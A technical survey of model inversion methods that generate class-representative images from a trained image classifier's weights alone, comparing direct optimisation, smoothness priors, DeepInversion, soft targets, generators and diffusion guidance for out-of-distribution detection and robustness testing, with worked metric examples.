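# Generating class-representative inputs from a trained image classifier, without its data, for out-of-distribution detection and robustness testing

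## The task, the terms and what the tester has access to

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on a large set of labelled images by adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs match the labels. Running the classifier requires only the weights, so developers often share them without the images. The recipient still has to decide when not to trust the classifier's output. Model inversion offers some help with this. It starts from an image of random noise and uses optimisation to alter the image until the network assigns it to a chosen class. The recipient can then use the resulting pictures, called class-representative inputs, in place of the missing images to build a reject option (a rule for when the classifier should not assign a class) or to test how easily small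 changes to an image alter the classifier's output.

Developers of breast-cancer screening classifiers sometimes release trained models without the training data. In *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers*, Stadnick, Witowski and colleagues (2021) packaged five trained classifiers with their weights so that any hospital could run them on its own mammograms. They argued that legal and ethical restrictions often prevent data sharing, and that sharing models might be an alternative. Three of the five classifiers were trained on New York University (NYU) mammograms, which remain private. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) confirms that NYU cannot release them, although its team will test outside models on part of the collection on request. The developers of VersaMammo, the network in *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation*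 (2025), put their code and weights on GitHub but withheld five datasets, citing patient privacy and data use agreements.

A hospital that downloads such a network cannot assume that it will work as well on the hospital's own images as it did on its developers' test images, though it may. GMIC, one of the NYU classifiers, ranked a breast with cancer above a breast without it 90.1% of the time on NYU's test images. On DDSM, an older public collection, the figure was 60.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Some of that gap may come from the mix of cases, since the DDSM test set contains no healthy patients. But GMIC reached 93.3% on CSAW-CC, a collection that none of the five classifiers had trained on.

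Privacy is only one reason why a tester may not have the training images. Begon and Geurts, in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning*, also list the size of some datasets, companies' reluctance to share data with competitors, and loss through carelessness or lack of storage. Dean and Sarkar (2023), in *Fantastic DNN Classifiers and How to Identify them without Data*, add that users may know little about how much data went into a network or how good it was. For example, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the US regulator had cleared, and found a study sample size for 323 of them and demographic characteristics for 31. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* found seven healthcare products whose makers had published nothing about the training data.

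### How the network arrives at a class

Dean and Sarkar describe a classifier as two functions applied in turn. A feature extractor converts the image into a shorter list of numbers, the feature vector, and a feature classifier converts that list into class probabilities. In ResNet18, the network they tested, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels enters as 3,072 numbers and leaves the extractor as 512. A linear layer then computes one score per class, called a logit. For a feature vector $u$, the logit of class $k$ is

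$$z_k = w_k \cdot u + b_k,$$

where the weight vector $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ are fixed after training. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the largest $p_k$.

Suppose there are three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. An image that matches every class badly can therefore get the same answer, with the same apparent confidence, as an image that matches one class fairly well. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, with no share left for "none of these". Confidence also depends on the length of the feature vector. If the constants $b_k$ are zero, doubling the length without changing the direction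 turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, which raises the top probability from 66.5% to 86.7%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and its top predicted digit had an average probability of 91%. For images of typeface characters, the average was 92%. Across their tests, however, unfamiliar images tended to get lower top probabilities than familiar ones. The top softmax probability is therefore a poor absolute measure of confidence, but comparing it across images still gives some indication of which ones are unfamiliar.

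Many networks hold a further trace of their training data, in their batch-normalisation layers. During training the network processes images in batches. At each such layer it takes every channel (one of the parallel maps of internal activations), subtracts the batch mean, divides by the batch standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps running averages of the means and variances. Chen, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing*, write the update for the mean as

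$$\mu_{\text{stored}} \leftarrow \lambda\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_{\text{batch}},$$

with a matching rule for the variance. After training, the layer standardises new images with the stored values, so anyone who has the weights has these statistics as well. They are a thin summary. Each channel contributes one mean and one variance, pooled over all classes, and the way channels vary together goes unrecorded.

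### Unfamiliar inputs and ambiguous ones

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that the classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, gives a more exact definition, in which a distribution is OOD when nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has almost none. For images, it applies this definition through labels. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. A picture of an apple or a mountain is OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier because it belongs to none of those classes.

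Near-OOD images closely resemble the training images, which makes them harder to detect than far-OOD images. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use two other sets of object photographs as near-OOD, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, after removing Tiny ImageNet pictures that overlap with CIFAR. Their far-OOD images are digits, textures and scenes, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and low-level appearance. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined the categories by the kind of shift. An image was near-OOD if only its subject was new, and far-OOD if its visual domain had also obviously changed. With ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them rather than by meaning. "Near" then means little more than "hard for current methods", so a near-OOD score on ImageNet doesn't measure quite the same thing as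 one on CIFAR-10.

An image can show a class the classifier knows and still differ from its training data, as with a blurry photograph of a dog or a tumour on a mammogram from an unfamiliar scanner. Zhang and colleagues call such images covariate-shifted ID and want the classifier to label them correctly. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines OOD as coming from a different distribution, which would make the new scanner's images OOD. A hospital has to choose between these definitions before it builds a detector, because a detector that rejects every image from a new scanner would fail under Zhang's definition but succeed under Liang's.

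A classifier should also decline some inputs that are not OOD. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), separates ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection is for inputs in regions where the model cannot recover the right answer, for instance because two known classes overlap there. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike anything in the training set, which may come from broken sensors, deliberate deception, gradual drift, or a situation nobody thought to include. A mammogram classifier, for example, would need ambiguity rejection for a borderline lesion and novelty rejection for a chest X-ray uploaded by mistake.

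The simplest reject option accepts an answer only if its softmax probability exceeds a threshold. This works well for ambiguity, because the two leading classes have almost equal probabilities near a decision boundary (where the preferred class changes). It catches novelty only if the unfamiliar image produces a low top probability, which the noise images at 91% did not. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity from novelty in two-class problems with conformal prediction, which tests each possible label against previous labelled examples and keeps the labels that fit. If both labels fit, the input is ambiguous; if neither does, they treat it as novel. This method requires real labelled examples.

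Boundary inputs are synthetic images at or near the point where the classifier's predicted class changes. They are ambiguous to the classifier by construction. Whether they resemble the novel images a hospital will receive depends on the hospital's images, so the generation method alone can't establish it.

### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each image an unfamiliarity score and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to accept or reject the image. For example, 20 ID and 10 OOD images might fall in this order from the lowest score to the highest: 16 ID, 4 OOD, 3 ID, 6 OOD and 1 ID.

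AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. The 10 OOD images and 20 ID images form 200 pairs. Four of the OOD images each score higher than 16 ID images, and the other 6 each score higher than 19. That makes 64 + 114 = 178 pairs, so the AUROC is 178/200, or 89%. A detector that scored at random would get 50%.

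FPR at 95% TPR (false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images. Here the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 ID images. Four of the 10 OOD images score below it, so the FPR is 40%. The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same detector. When Liang and colleagues tested the plain softmax score on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as the OOD set, the AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR at 95% TPR was 34.7%.

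Papers disagree about which group is "positive". Liang and colleagues use the term for ID images, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), whereas Zhang and colleagues and Begon and Geurts use it for OOD images. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the same either way if one also reverses the sign of the score. But FPR at 95% TPR depends on the choice. With OOD as positive, it is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, the detector must catch all 10 OOD images to reach that level, and it then rejects 4 of the 20 ID images, so its FPR is 20% instead of 40%. Chen and colleagues treat ID as positive but report "TNR at 95% TPR", the share of OOD images correctly rejected. This is 100% minus the FPR with ID as positive, or 60% in the example.

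Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are in use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incoming images are OOD and the detector has the 40% FPR above. It would reject 6 of those 10, together with about 50 of the 990 ID images, so only about one in nine rejected images would be OOD. Users without data also cannot set a threshold at 95% ID acceptance, because they have no ID images on which to measure it. Begon and Geurts report only AUROC, partly for this reason.

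### Levels of access

Begon and Geurts define a "sample-free" setting in which the tester has no images, either in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD), but has white-box access, meaning the tester knows the network's exact structure and all its parameters. A user who can only send images to a hosted classifier and read its answers has less access. Begon and Geurts also rule out altering the network, because without data nobody could check whether the change had done harm. "Data-free" describes methods that work from the trained network alone.

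People often use "data-free" loosely for methods that need no examples of unfamiliar inputs but do need the whole training set. "Outlier-free" is a better name for these methods. For example, *TIE* (Suhail, Afroz and Sethi, 2025) uses no outside out-of-distribution images, but it retrains the classifier on the real training set in every round.

| What the tester has | What this allows | Examples |
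|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Scoring inputs by the network's activations and stored statistics; generating synthetic inputs | C2IR, from Chen and colleagues; the sample-free indicators of Begon and Geurts; the quality metrics of Dean and Sarkar |
| Weights and a few real images | Adjusting the rejection threshold | Collecting samples during deployment, as Begon and Geurts advise |
| Full training data, no outliers | Retraining; measuring the features of real images | TIE, from Suhail and colleagues |
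| Full training data and outliers | Training or tuning against real unfamiliar images | Training with outliers, which Zhang and colleagues benchmark with separate OOD training images |

The tester's level of access limits which kinds of reject option are possible. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish dependent rejectors, which use the output or properties of a trained classifier, from integrated rejectors, which add rejection as an extra output and learn it together with the classes. A tester who has only the weights can add a dependent rejector without changing the network. TIE's reject class, an extra output for unfamiliar inputs, is an integrated rejector.

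The levels describe what a method needs to run, but evaluating it usually requires more. Chen and colleagues tested C2IR on 10,000 real CIFAR-10 images mixed with 10,000 images from other datasets. A user with only the weights could not repeat that test.

The level of access a method needs can also depend on how its settings are chosen. ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues proposed, divides the logits by a constant and slightly perturbs each image before computing the softmax score. They chose the constant and the size of the perturbation with 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. Chen and colleagues, who ran ODIN for comparison, took both settings from the original training data. Begon and Geurts used default values, which made ODIN sample-free, though they note that the default perturbation had been worked out on CIFAR images.

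## Generating inputs that represent each class

Model inversion reduces a loss in the same way as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the pixels. Dean and Sarkar use a very simple version, which they run once for each class:

1. Choose a class $k$ and fill an image $x$ with random values between 0 and 1.
2. Run the image through the classifier and compute the cross-entropy between its output and a one-hot target, a list with 1 for class $k$ and 0 for every other class. This reduces to $\mathcal{L} = -\log p_k$.
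3. Backpropagate the loss to the pixels. The result is the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value.
4. Divide the gradient by its length and take a step of size $\alpha$ against it:
$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert}.$$
5. Return to step 2 until $p_k$ is high enough or a set number of steps has passed.

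The division in step 4 stops the steps from shrinking by making each one move the image a distance of $\alpha$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$, where $y$ is the target. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the target is the third class, the gradient is (0.665, 0.245, −0.910), so a step against it raises the third logit and lowers the other two. Once $p_k$ reaches 99.9%, no entry is larger than 0.001 in magnitude, so an ordinary gradient step would hardly change the image.

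Dean and Sarkar set $\alpha$ to 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and to 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a step of 0.01 spread evenly over them changes each by about 0.0002, roughly a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image (about 0.004). Even 1,000 steps in the same direction would move the image a distance of only 10, while two random starting images are typically about 23 apart. The finished image can therefore still look like noise even when the classifier assigns its class a probability close to 1. The update can also push values below 0 or above 1, so an implementation should clip them.

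Dean and Sarkar compared the feature vectors of these images with those of real training images. For one CIFAR-100 class, the synthetic activations were near or above the upper quartile of the real ones, and those of the most active neurons were far above it. Minimizing the loss encourages this because a longer feature vector can raise confidence, and the loss keeps falling as confidence rises. Five random starts also produced similar feature profiles, more so in a network trained on all the data than in one trained on a small part of it. Repeating the procedure with new noise may therefore add less variety than the pixel differences suggest.

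### Maximising a logit or a probability

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this kind of optimisation to visualise what an ImageNet classifier had learned about each class. They credited the technique to a 2009 report by Erhan and colleagues, who had searched for the input that most strongly activates a chosen neuron. Simonyan and colleagues looked for the image that maximises

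$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2,$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the second term keeps pixel values small. They started from an image of zeros and added the mean training image to the result, so their procedure needs one item computed from the training data.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because an optimiser can raise the softmax probability just by lowering the other logits. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and the third class is the target. If the first two fall to −8 and −9, the third class's probability rises to 99.95% although its own logit hasn't changed. The image then contains evidence against the other classes but no new evidence for the target. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less clear.

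Dean and Sarkar's cross-entropy has the same weakness, but it suits testing better in one respect. A cross-entropy below 0.69 guarantees that the classifier will choose the class, because $p_k$ is then above 50%, whereas a high logit doesn't because another logit may be higher.

### Smoothness priors

A classifier can ignore much of the fine detail in an image. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014) makes this point and recovers some of the detail with a prior, a penalty on images that look unnatural. One such penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

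$$\mathcal{R}_{TV}(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right]^{\beta/2}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ determines whether sharp or gradual changes in brightness are penalised more. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row, either in one jump or in ten equal steps. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1 in both cases. With $\beta = 2$, it is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the gradual rise, which favours blur. With $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty for the gradual rise is about 3.2, which favours sharp edges. Photographs have many sharp edges, and values below 1 match their statistics better. In inversion, however, such values worsen a known artefact in which changes concentrate at isolated points or curves. The 2014 paper therefore uses $\beta$ above 1, although this makes the images less sharp.

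*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) uses one objective, with priors of this kind, both to reconstruct an image from its activations and to maximise a chosen output. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) replaces total variation with an untrained convolutional network. The network's output is the image, and the optimiser adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. Photographs reconstructed this way from the activations of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, were much clearer than those reconstructed with total variation. But those activations came from real photographs, so they contained far more information than a class label does.

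Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, measured how much each constraint adds to the usefulness of the images. They inverted a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, the teacher. They then trained a second network, the student, from scratch to copy the teacher's outputs on the synthetic images, and tested it on real ones. For a teacher and student of the same design (VGG-11), the results were:

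| Terms in the inversion loss | Student accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 13.55% |
| Plus smoothness and pixel-size penalties | 36.59% |
| Plus batch-normalisation matching | 84.16% |
| Plus disagreement between teacher and student | 90.78% |
| The teacher itself | 92.34% |

The student learned almost nothing from images made with cross-entropy alone, as its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Making the images smoother helped, but using the batch-normalisation statistics gave the largest gain.

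### Matching the stored statistics

Yin and colleagues call their method DeepInversion. It adds a penalty when the activations of the synthetic images have means and variances that differ from the ones stored in the network. Its full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha_{tv}\mathcal{R}_{TV} + \alpha_{2}\lVert \hat{x}\rVert_2 + \alpha_f \sum_l \Big( \lVert \mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l^{\text{stored}} \rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_l^{2,\text{stored}} \rVert_2 \Big),$$

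where the sum runs over layers, $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ are the mean and variance of each channel over the current batch of synthetic images, and each $\alpha$ is a weight. The penalty works against exaggerated activations, because an unusually strong response moves the batch mean away from the stored one.

Because the penalty applies to the whole batch, its mix of classes matters. Suppose a channel averages 0 for cats and 4 for trucks, with a variance of 1 within each class, and both classes are equally common. The stored mean is then 2 and the stored variance is 5. A batch of only cats can't match those values unless its images differ from real cats on that channel, but a batch with equal numbers of cats and trucks can match them while each class keeps its own average. So it's safer to mix classes in roughly their training proportions, if the tester knows them.

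The combined loss can still recover some class-specific information that the pooled statistics lack. Chen and colleagues generated 2,500 images per class for C2IR, their data-free detector, using cross-entropy and batch-normalisation matching without a smoothness prior. For the CIFAR-10 bird class, the mean activations of the synthetic images were closer to those of real birds than the stored averages were.

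Other networks also usually recognized the intended class of DeepInversion images. Yin and colleagues generated images from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and four other ImageNet classifiers gave 80.1% to 94.4% of them the intended label. For images generated with only the smoothness and pixel-size penalties, the range was 6.7% to 28.0%. This suggests that DeepInversion images contain features that many networks use, though all five networks were trained on the same dataset and may have learned some of the same quirks from it.

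A batch can match the stored statistics and still contain many similar images. To make the images more varied, the version of the student experiment called Adaptive DeepInversion adds a last term that favours images on which the teacher and student disagree. The term is $1 - \mathrm{JS}(p_T, p_S)$, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between the two networks' output probabilities. As the student learns the existing images, the optimiser has to find new ones that the student still gets wrong. A tester who wants images for a reject option would have to train a student just for this term.

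On ImageNet, after 90 passes through the training images, a student reached 68.0% accuracy with 140,000 DeepInversion images, 72.3% with 127,000 photographs from MS COCO (a separate collection), and 76.1% with 215,000 real ImageNet images. Longer training and an augmentation method that blends images raised the DeepInversion result to 73.8%, compared with 77.26% for the teacher. Photographs of roughly the right kind may therefore be worth using alongside the synthetic images if a tester can collect them, even without labels.

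Optimising 215,000 images at full resolution took 2,800 hours of computing on Nvidia V100 chips. Optimising a half-size image first and then enlarging it was 10.7 times faster, producing 84 images in six minutes on one chip. At that rate, ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 12 hours.

The weights in the loss are harder to choose without data. Yin and colleagues tried several on CIFAR-10 and kept those that gave the best student accuracy. If that accuracy was measured on real images, as their reported figures were, a tester without data couldn't repeat the search. Reusing their values is also risky, since $\alpha_f$ was between 1 and 100 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet. They also saw the style of the images change with these settings. Colours and backgrounds tended to be similar across images, with plain green for grass and plain blue for ocean. They suggest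 that the classifier may keep only the details it needs, or that starting every image from the same kind of noise may limit the variety.

### Soft targets

Changing the target also varies the images. A one-hot target gives every wrong class zero probability, whereas a classifier shown a real image of a cat may well give more probability to dog than to truck. In *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation in Deep Networks*, Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2019) use soft targets, which divide the probability among several classes. They call the resulting images data impressions, to distinguish them from the class impressions that one-hot targets produce.

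The method estimates which classes are alike from the weights of the last layer. The similarity of classes $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

$$C(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert w_j\rVert}.$$

Nayak and colleagues rescale each row of this table to run from 0 to 1, then use row $k$ to generate random targets for class $k$. They draw these targets from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to one. Its parameters are the entries of the row multiplied by a constant $\beta$ (unrelated to the exponent in total variation). The parameters must be positive, but the rescaling sets the entry for the least similar class to 0, so an implementation has to add a small constant.

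Suppose a classifier has the classes cat, dog and truck, and the row for cat is 1, 0.6 and 0.01. The average target then gives 62% to cat, 37% to dog and under 1% to truck. Changing $\beta$ only changes how much individual targets vary around these averages. With $\beta = 1$, they vary widely. With $\beta = 0.01$, nearly every target is close to one-hot, and about 37% of the targets drawn for cat have dog as the top class. This is harmless if the images are only used to train a student, because the student is trained to match the teacher's whole output. A tester who wants examples of cats should label each image by its actual top class, or discard the targets whose top class is not cat.

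The optimiser then adjusts a noise image until the classifier's output matches the target. In this step, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 20, so a 62% to 37% split between cat and dog requires the cat logit to exceed the dog logit by about 10. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the classifier would give the same image more than 99.99% for cat. Soft targets at a high temperature therefore seldom produce ambiguous images near a decision boundary.

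In tests like those of Yin and colleagues, students trained on data impressions reached 98.77% accuracy on MNIST, 79.62% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 69.56% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.25%, 89.66% and 80.08% for students trained on the real images. The gap was wider on the harder datasets, but data impressions consistently beat class impressions. Nayak and colleagues used no smoothness prior or batch-normalisation matching, and most of their images looked unlike real ones. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) used the same images for other tasks, including adapting a model to a new kind of data and generating one perturbation that fools a classifier on many images.

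### Training a generator

The methods above optimise the images themselves. The alternative is to train a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images. Training takes time, but each new image then needs only one pass through the generator. *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) and *Network Inversion and Its Applications* (Suhail, Tang and Sethi, 2024) develop this approach for small convolutional classifiers.

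The generator receives a latent vector, a list of random numbers that provides variety, and a conditioning vector $\tilde{y}$ that indicates the class. The conditioning vector is the softmax of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, one per class, and its largest entry marks the target class $k$. Halfway through generation, the generator also receives a square grid with ones in row $k$ and column $k$ and zeros elsewhere. The classifier, whose weights stay fixed, then labels the generated image, and training adjusts the generator to reduce the loss.

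Suhail and Sethi use the conditioning vector because a plain class label with cross-entropy alone led to mode collapse, in which the generator finds a few images that satisfy the loss and keeps producing them. Many different conditioning vectors mark the same class, so the generator has to respond to a wider range of inputs. With $q$ for the classifier's output on a generated image, the loss in their paper is

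$$\alpha \sum_i \tilde{y}_i \log\frac{\tilde{y}_i}{q_i} \;-\; \beta \log q_k \;+\; \gamma\,\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos\theta_{ij}.$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the classifier's output equals the conditioning vector. The second is cross-entropy to the one-hot target. The third is the average cosine similarity between the feature vectors of the $N$ images in a batch, and it falls as the images become more varied. Suhail, Tang and Sethi add a fourth term, which pushes the feature vectors towards being orthogonal.

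The KL and cross-entropy terms pull in different directions. For ten classes, the largest entry of a conditioning vector is typically about one third, while the one-hot target asks for 100%. Apart from a constant, the two terms together equal cross-entropy to a weighted average of the two targets,

$$\frac{\alpha\,\tilde{y} + \beta\, e_k}{\alpha+\beta},$$

where $e_k$ is the one-hot target. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the best output for these terms gives the top class about 67%. The ratio of the two weights therefore controls how confident the classifier should be about the generated images.

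### An error in the printed TIE loss

TIE, which retrains a classifier to reject some of its own generated inputs, uses the same kind of generator. The paper by Suhail and colleagues prints the loss differently, however, and anyone who implemented the printed version would get a different method. Its first two terms share a single target $y$, which may be soft or one-hot. For any such target,

$$\sum_i y_i \log\frac{y_i}{q_i} = -\sum_i y_i\log q_i \;-\; H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_i y_i \log y_i.$$

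The left side is the KL divergence and the first sum on the right is the cross-entropy. They differ by the target's entropy, $H(y)$, which doesn't depend on the generator, so their gradients are identical and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act as a single weight, $\alpha + \beta$. The two Network Inversion papers avoid this by using the soft conditioning vector as the target in the KL term and its top class as the target in the cross-entropy.

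A more serious problem is that the cosine term in TIE's printed loss averages $1 - \cos\theta_{ij}$ instead of $\cos\theta_{ij}$. The printed term is 0 for two images with identical features and 1 for two with features at right angles, so minimising it with a positive weight $\gamma$ would make the images more alike, which is the collapse that the term should prevent. Both Network Inversion papers print the plain cosine, which has the right sign.

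According to the text of the TIE paper, the KL term matches the output to the conditioning vector, the cross-entropy term aligns images with their classes, and the cosine term enforces diversity. This description fits the earlier formula, so the mistake may be only in the printed equation, though the text alone doesn't show which version produced the results. A new implementation should use the soft vector for KL, the one-hot label for cross-entropy, and the plain cosine.

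Even the correct cosine term can produce the wrong kind of variety, because it separates all the images in a batch, including those of the same class. Real images of one class often have similar features, which helps the classifier group them. Suhail, Tang and Sethi found that the generated images of each class formed two clusters, and that more clusters appeared as they increased the term's weight. They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a few active components, and found that real and generated images of the same class activated different components. More than 95% of their generated images received the intended label, but that figure doesn't measure how closely the images resemble the training data.

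### Adversarially trained classifiers

Inversion gives more recognisable images when the developer has trained the classifier to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximised class scores on such networks without any smoothness prior. Ordinary training reduces the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst loss that any allowed perturbation $\delta$ can cause:

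$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

For example, suppose a faint texture measures 0 in cats and 0.1 in dogs, and a perturbation can change the measurement by up to 0.5. An ordinary classifier can use this texture to tell cats from dogs, so inversion can make it confidently label noise "dog" by adding a pattern nobody would notice. During adversarial training, perturbations can give any cat the dog texture and any dog the cat texture, so relying on the texture no longer reduces the loss. Features that take much larger changes to alter, such as the shape of the snout, remain useful, so raising the resulting network's dog score requires visible changes.

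Santurkar and colleagues scored their images with two metrics. The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels each image confidently and the images cover many classes. On ImageNet, their images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a generative model trained on real images, and 331.9 for real images. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. Their images did worse than BigGAN's on this metric, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that other classifiers also tend to label optimised images very confidently, which raises the Inception Score. The Fréchet distance is more relevant to a tester who wants the images to stand in for real data.

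The published method needs real data, because it starts each image from a random draw whose mean and covariance come from real images of the class. A tester could start from noise instead, but the scores above wouldn't apply. The tester also can't make an ordinary network robust without retraining it on data. The method is therefore usable mainly by developers, who would have to accept lower accuracy. The robust ImageNet network classified 45% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50 that Yin and colleagues inverted.

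### Vision transformers

Vision transformers split an image into square patches and use attention to combine information across them. Most have no batch-normalisation layers, so they store no statistics for generated images to match. *Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) instead uses cross-entropy plus total variation, and focuses on reducing computation. Optimising 128 images of 224 by 224 pixels against DeiT-Base, a common vision transformer, took about an hour on an RTX A6000 graphics card.

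One layer needs about $12Nd^2 + 2N^2d$ operations to process $N$ patches, each represented by $d$ numbers. With DeiT-Base's 196 patches and 768 numbers per patch, the $2N^2d$ term is 4% of the total, so halving the number of patches roughly halves the work. *Sparse Model Inversion* (2025) reduces the work by gradually dropping the patches that receive little attention. To test whether the choice of patches matters, Heo and Choi kept about a quarter of them, chosen by high attention, by low attention, at random or from the top of the image, and used the results to fine-tune a network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 92.5% and 92.8% with all four methods. Patches that were uninformative early on had become useful after further optimisation.

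Heo and Choi's method saves the most important patches as a finished image at set points and continues optimising the rest. With four such points, one run gives four images that each contain a quarter of the patches. It ran at 6.40 steps per second, against 3.92 for Sparse Model Inversion at a similar sparsity and 1.10 for optimising every patch. They then used the images to compress an ImageNet transformer. Accuracy after compression was 80.15%, against 79.85% with Sparse Model Inversion and 80.19% with complete images. They averaged only two runs, so the differences in accuracy are less certain than the differences in speed. A quarter of an image may be enough for compressing a network, but optimising every patch, though slower, is the safer choice for a reject option or a robustness test because these have to handle complete images.

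Developers can also compute the missing statistics. *InvCoSS* (2025), a method for training medical imaging models on one dataset after another, passes each dataset through the transformer after training on it and records the mean and variance of the features at each layer. These statistics serve as targets when the original images are no longer available. A recipient can use them only if the developer supplies them with the weights. Developers who withhold images for privacy should check what the statistics might reveal before sharing them, since model inversion can expose sensitive information about the training data.

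### Diffusion models as a source of realism

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it produces a realistic picture in many small steps. The tester can steer this process toward a class by adding the gradient of the classifier's output for that class at each step. The diffusion model keeps the image realistic, which the priors above do only approximately.

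*GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) steers Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, away from the known classes to make OOD images for training a detector. It uses two signals. One is the energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is high when all the logits are low. The other is the distance from a generated image's features to those of real training images, so only the energy can be used without the training data. The method starts near a known class by putting the class name in the text prompt, then uses the gradient to move away from it. A tester could make class-representative inputs by replacing the energy with the cross-entropy for a chosen class, because the guidance framework that *GOOD* uses accepts any differentiable target, but the paper's experiments don't test this.

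Such images would be harder to interpret than those from inversion alone. The method needs none of the classifier's training images, but Stable Diffusion learned what a dog looks like from its own training images, so a convincing dog may reveal little about the data behind the classifier. With a mammogram classifier, a general-purpose diffusion model might make the results look more like ordinary photographs or leave out details that matter for diagnosis.

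### Choosing a method

DeepInversion with mixed classes is a sensible default for a convolutional network with batch normalisation. The batch normalisation statistics it uses come with the weights, and they contributed the largest gain in the student experiment. Soft targets can add variety if the tester checks the label of each image. A generator makes more sense when the tester needs a very large number of images.

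| Method | Access needed | Cost | Diversity | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation, as in Dean and Sarkar | Weights | One optimisation per image | Low; different starts gave similar features | Images that look like noise, with exaggerated activations |
| Smoothness priors | Weights | Slightly more than direct optimisation | Low | Blurred images that teach a student little |
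| DeepInversion, from Yin and colleagues | Weights with stored batch-normalisation statistics | 84 ImageNet-sized images in six minutes on one V100 | Moderate; higher with a student network | Similar colours and simplified backgrounds |
| Data impressions, from Nayak and colleagues | Weights | One optimisation per image | Higher than with one-hot targets | Targets that favour a class other than the intended one |
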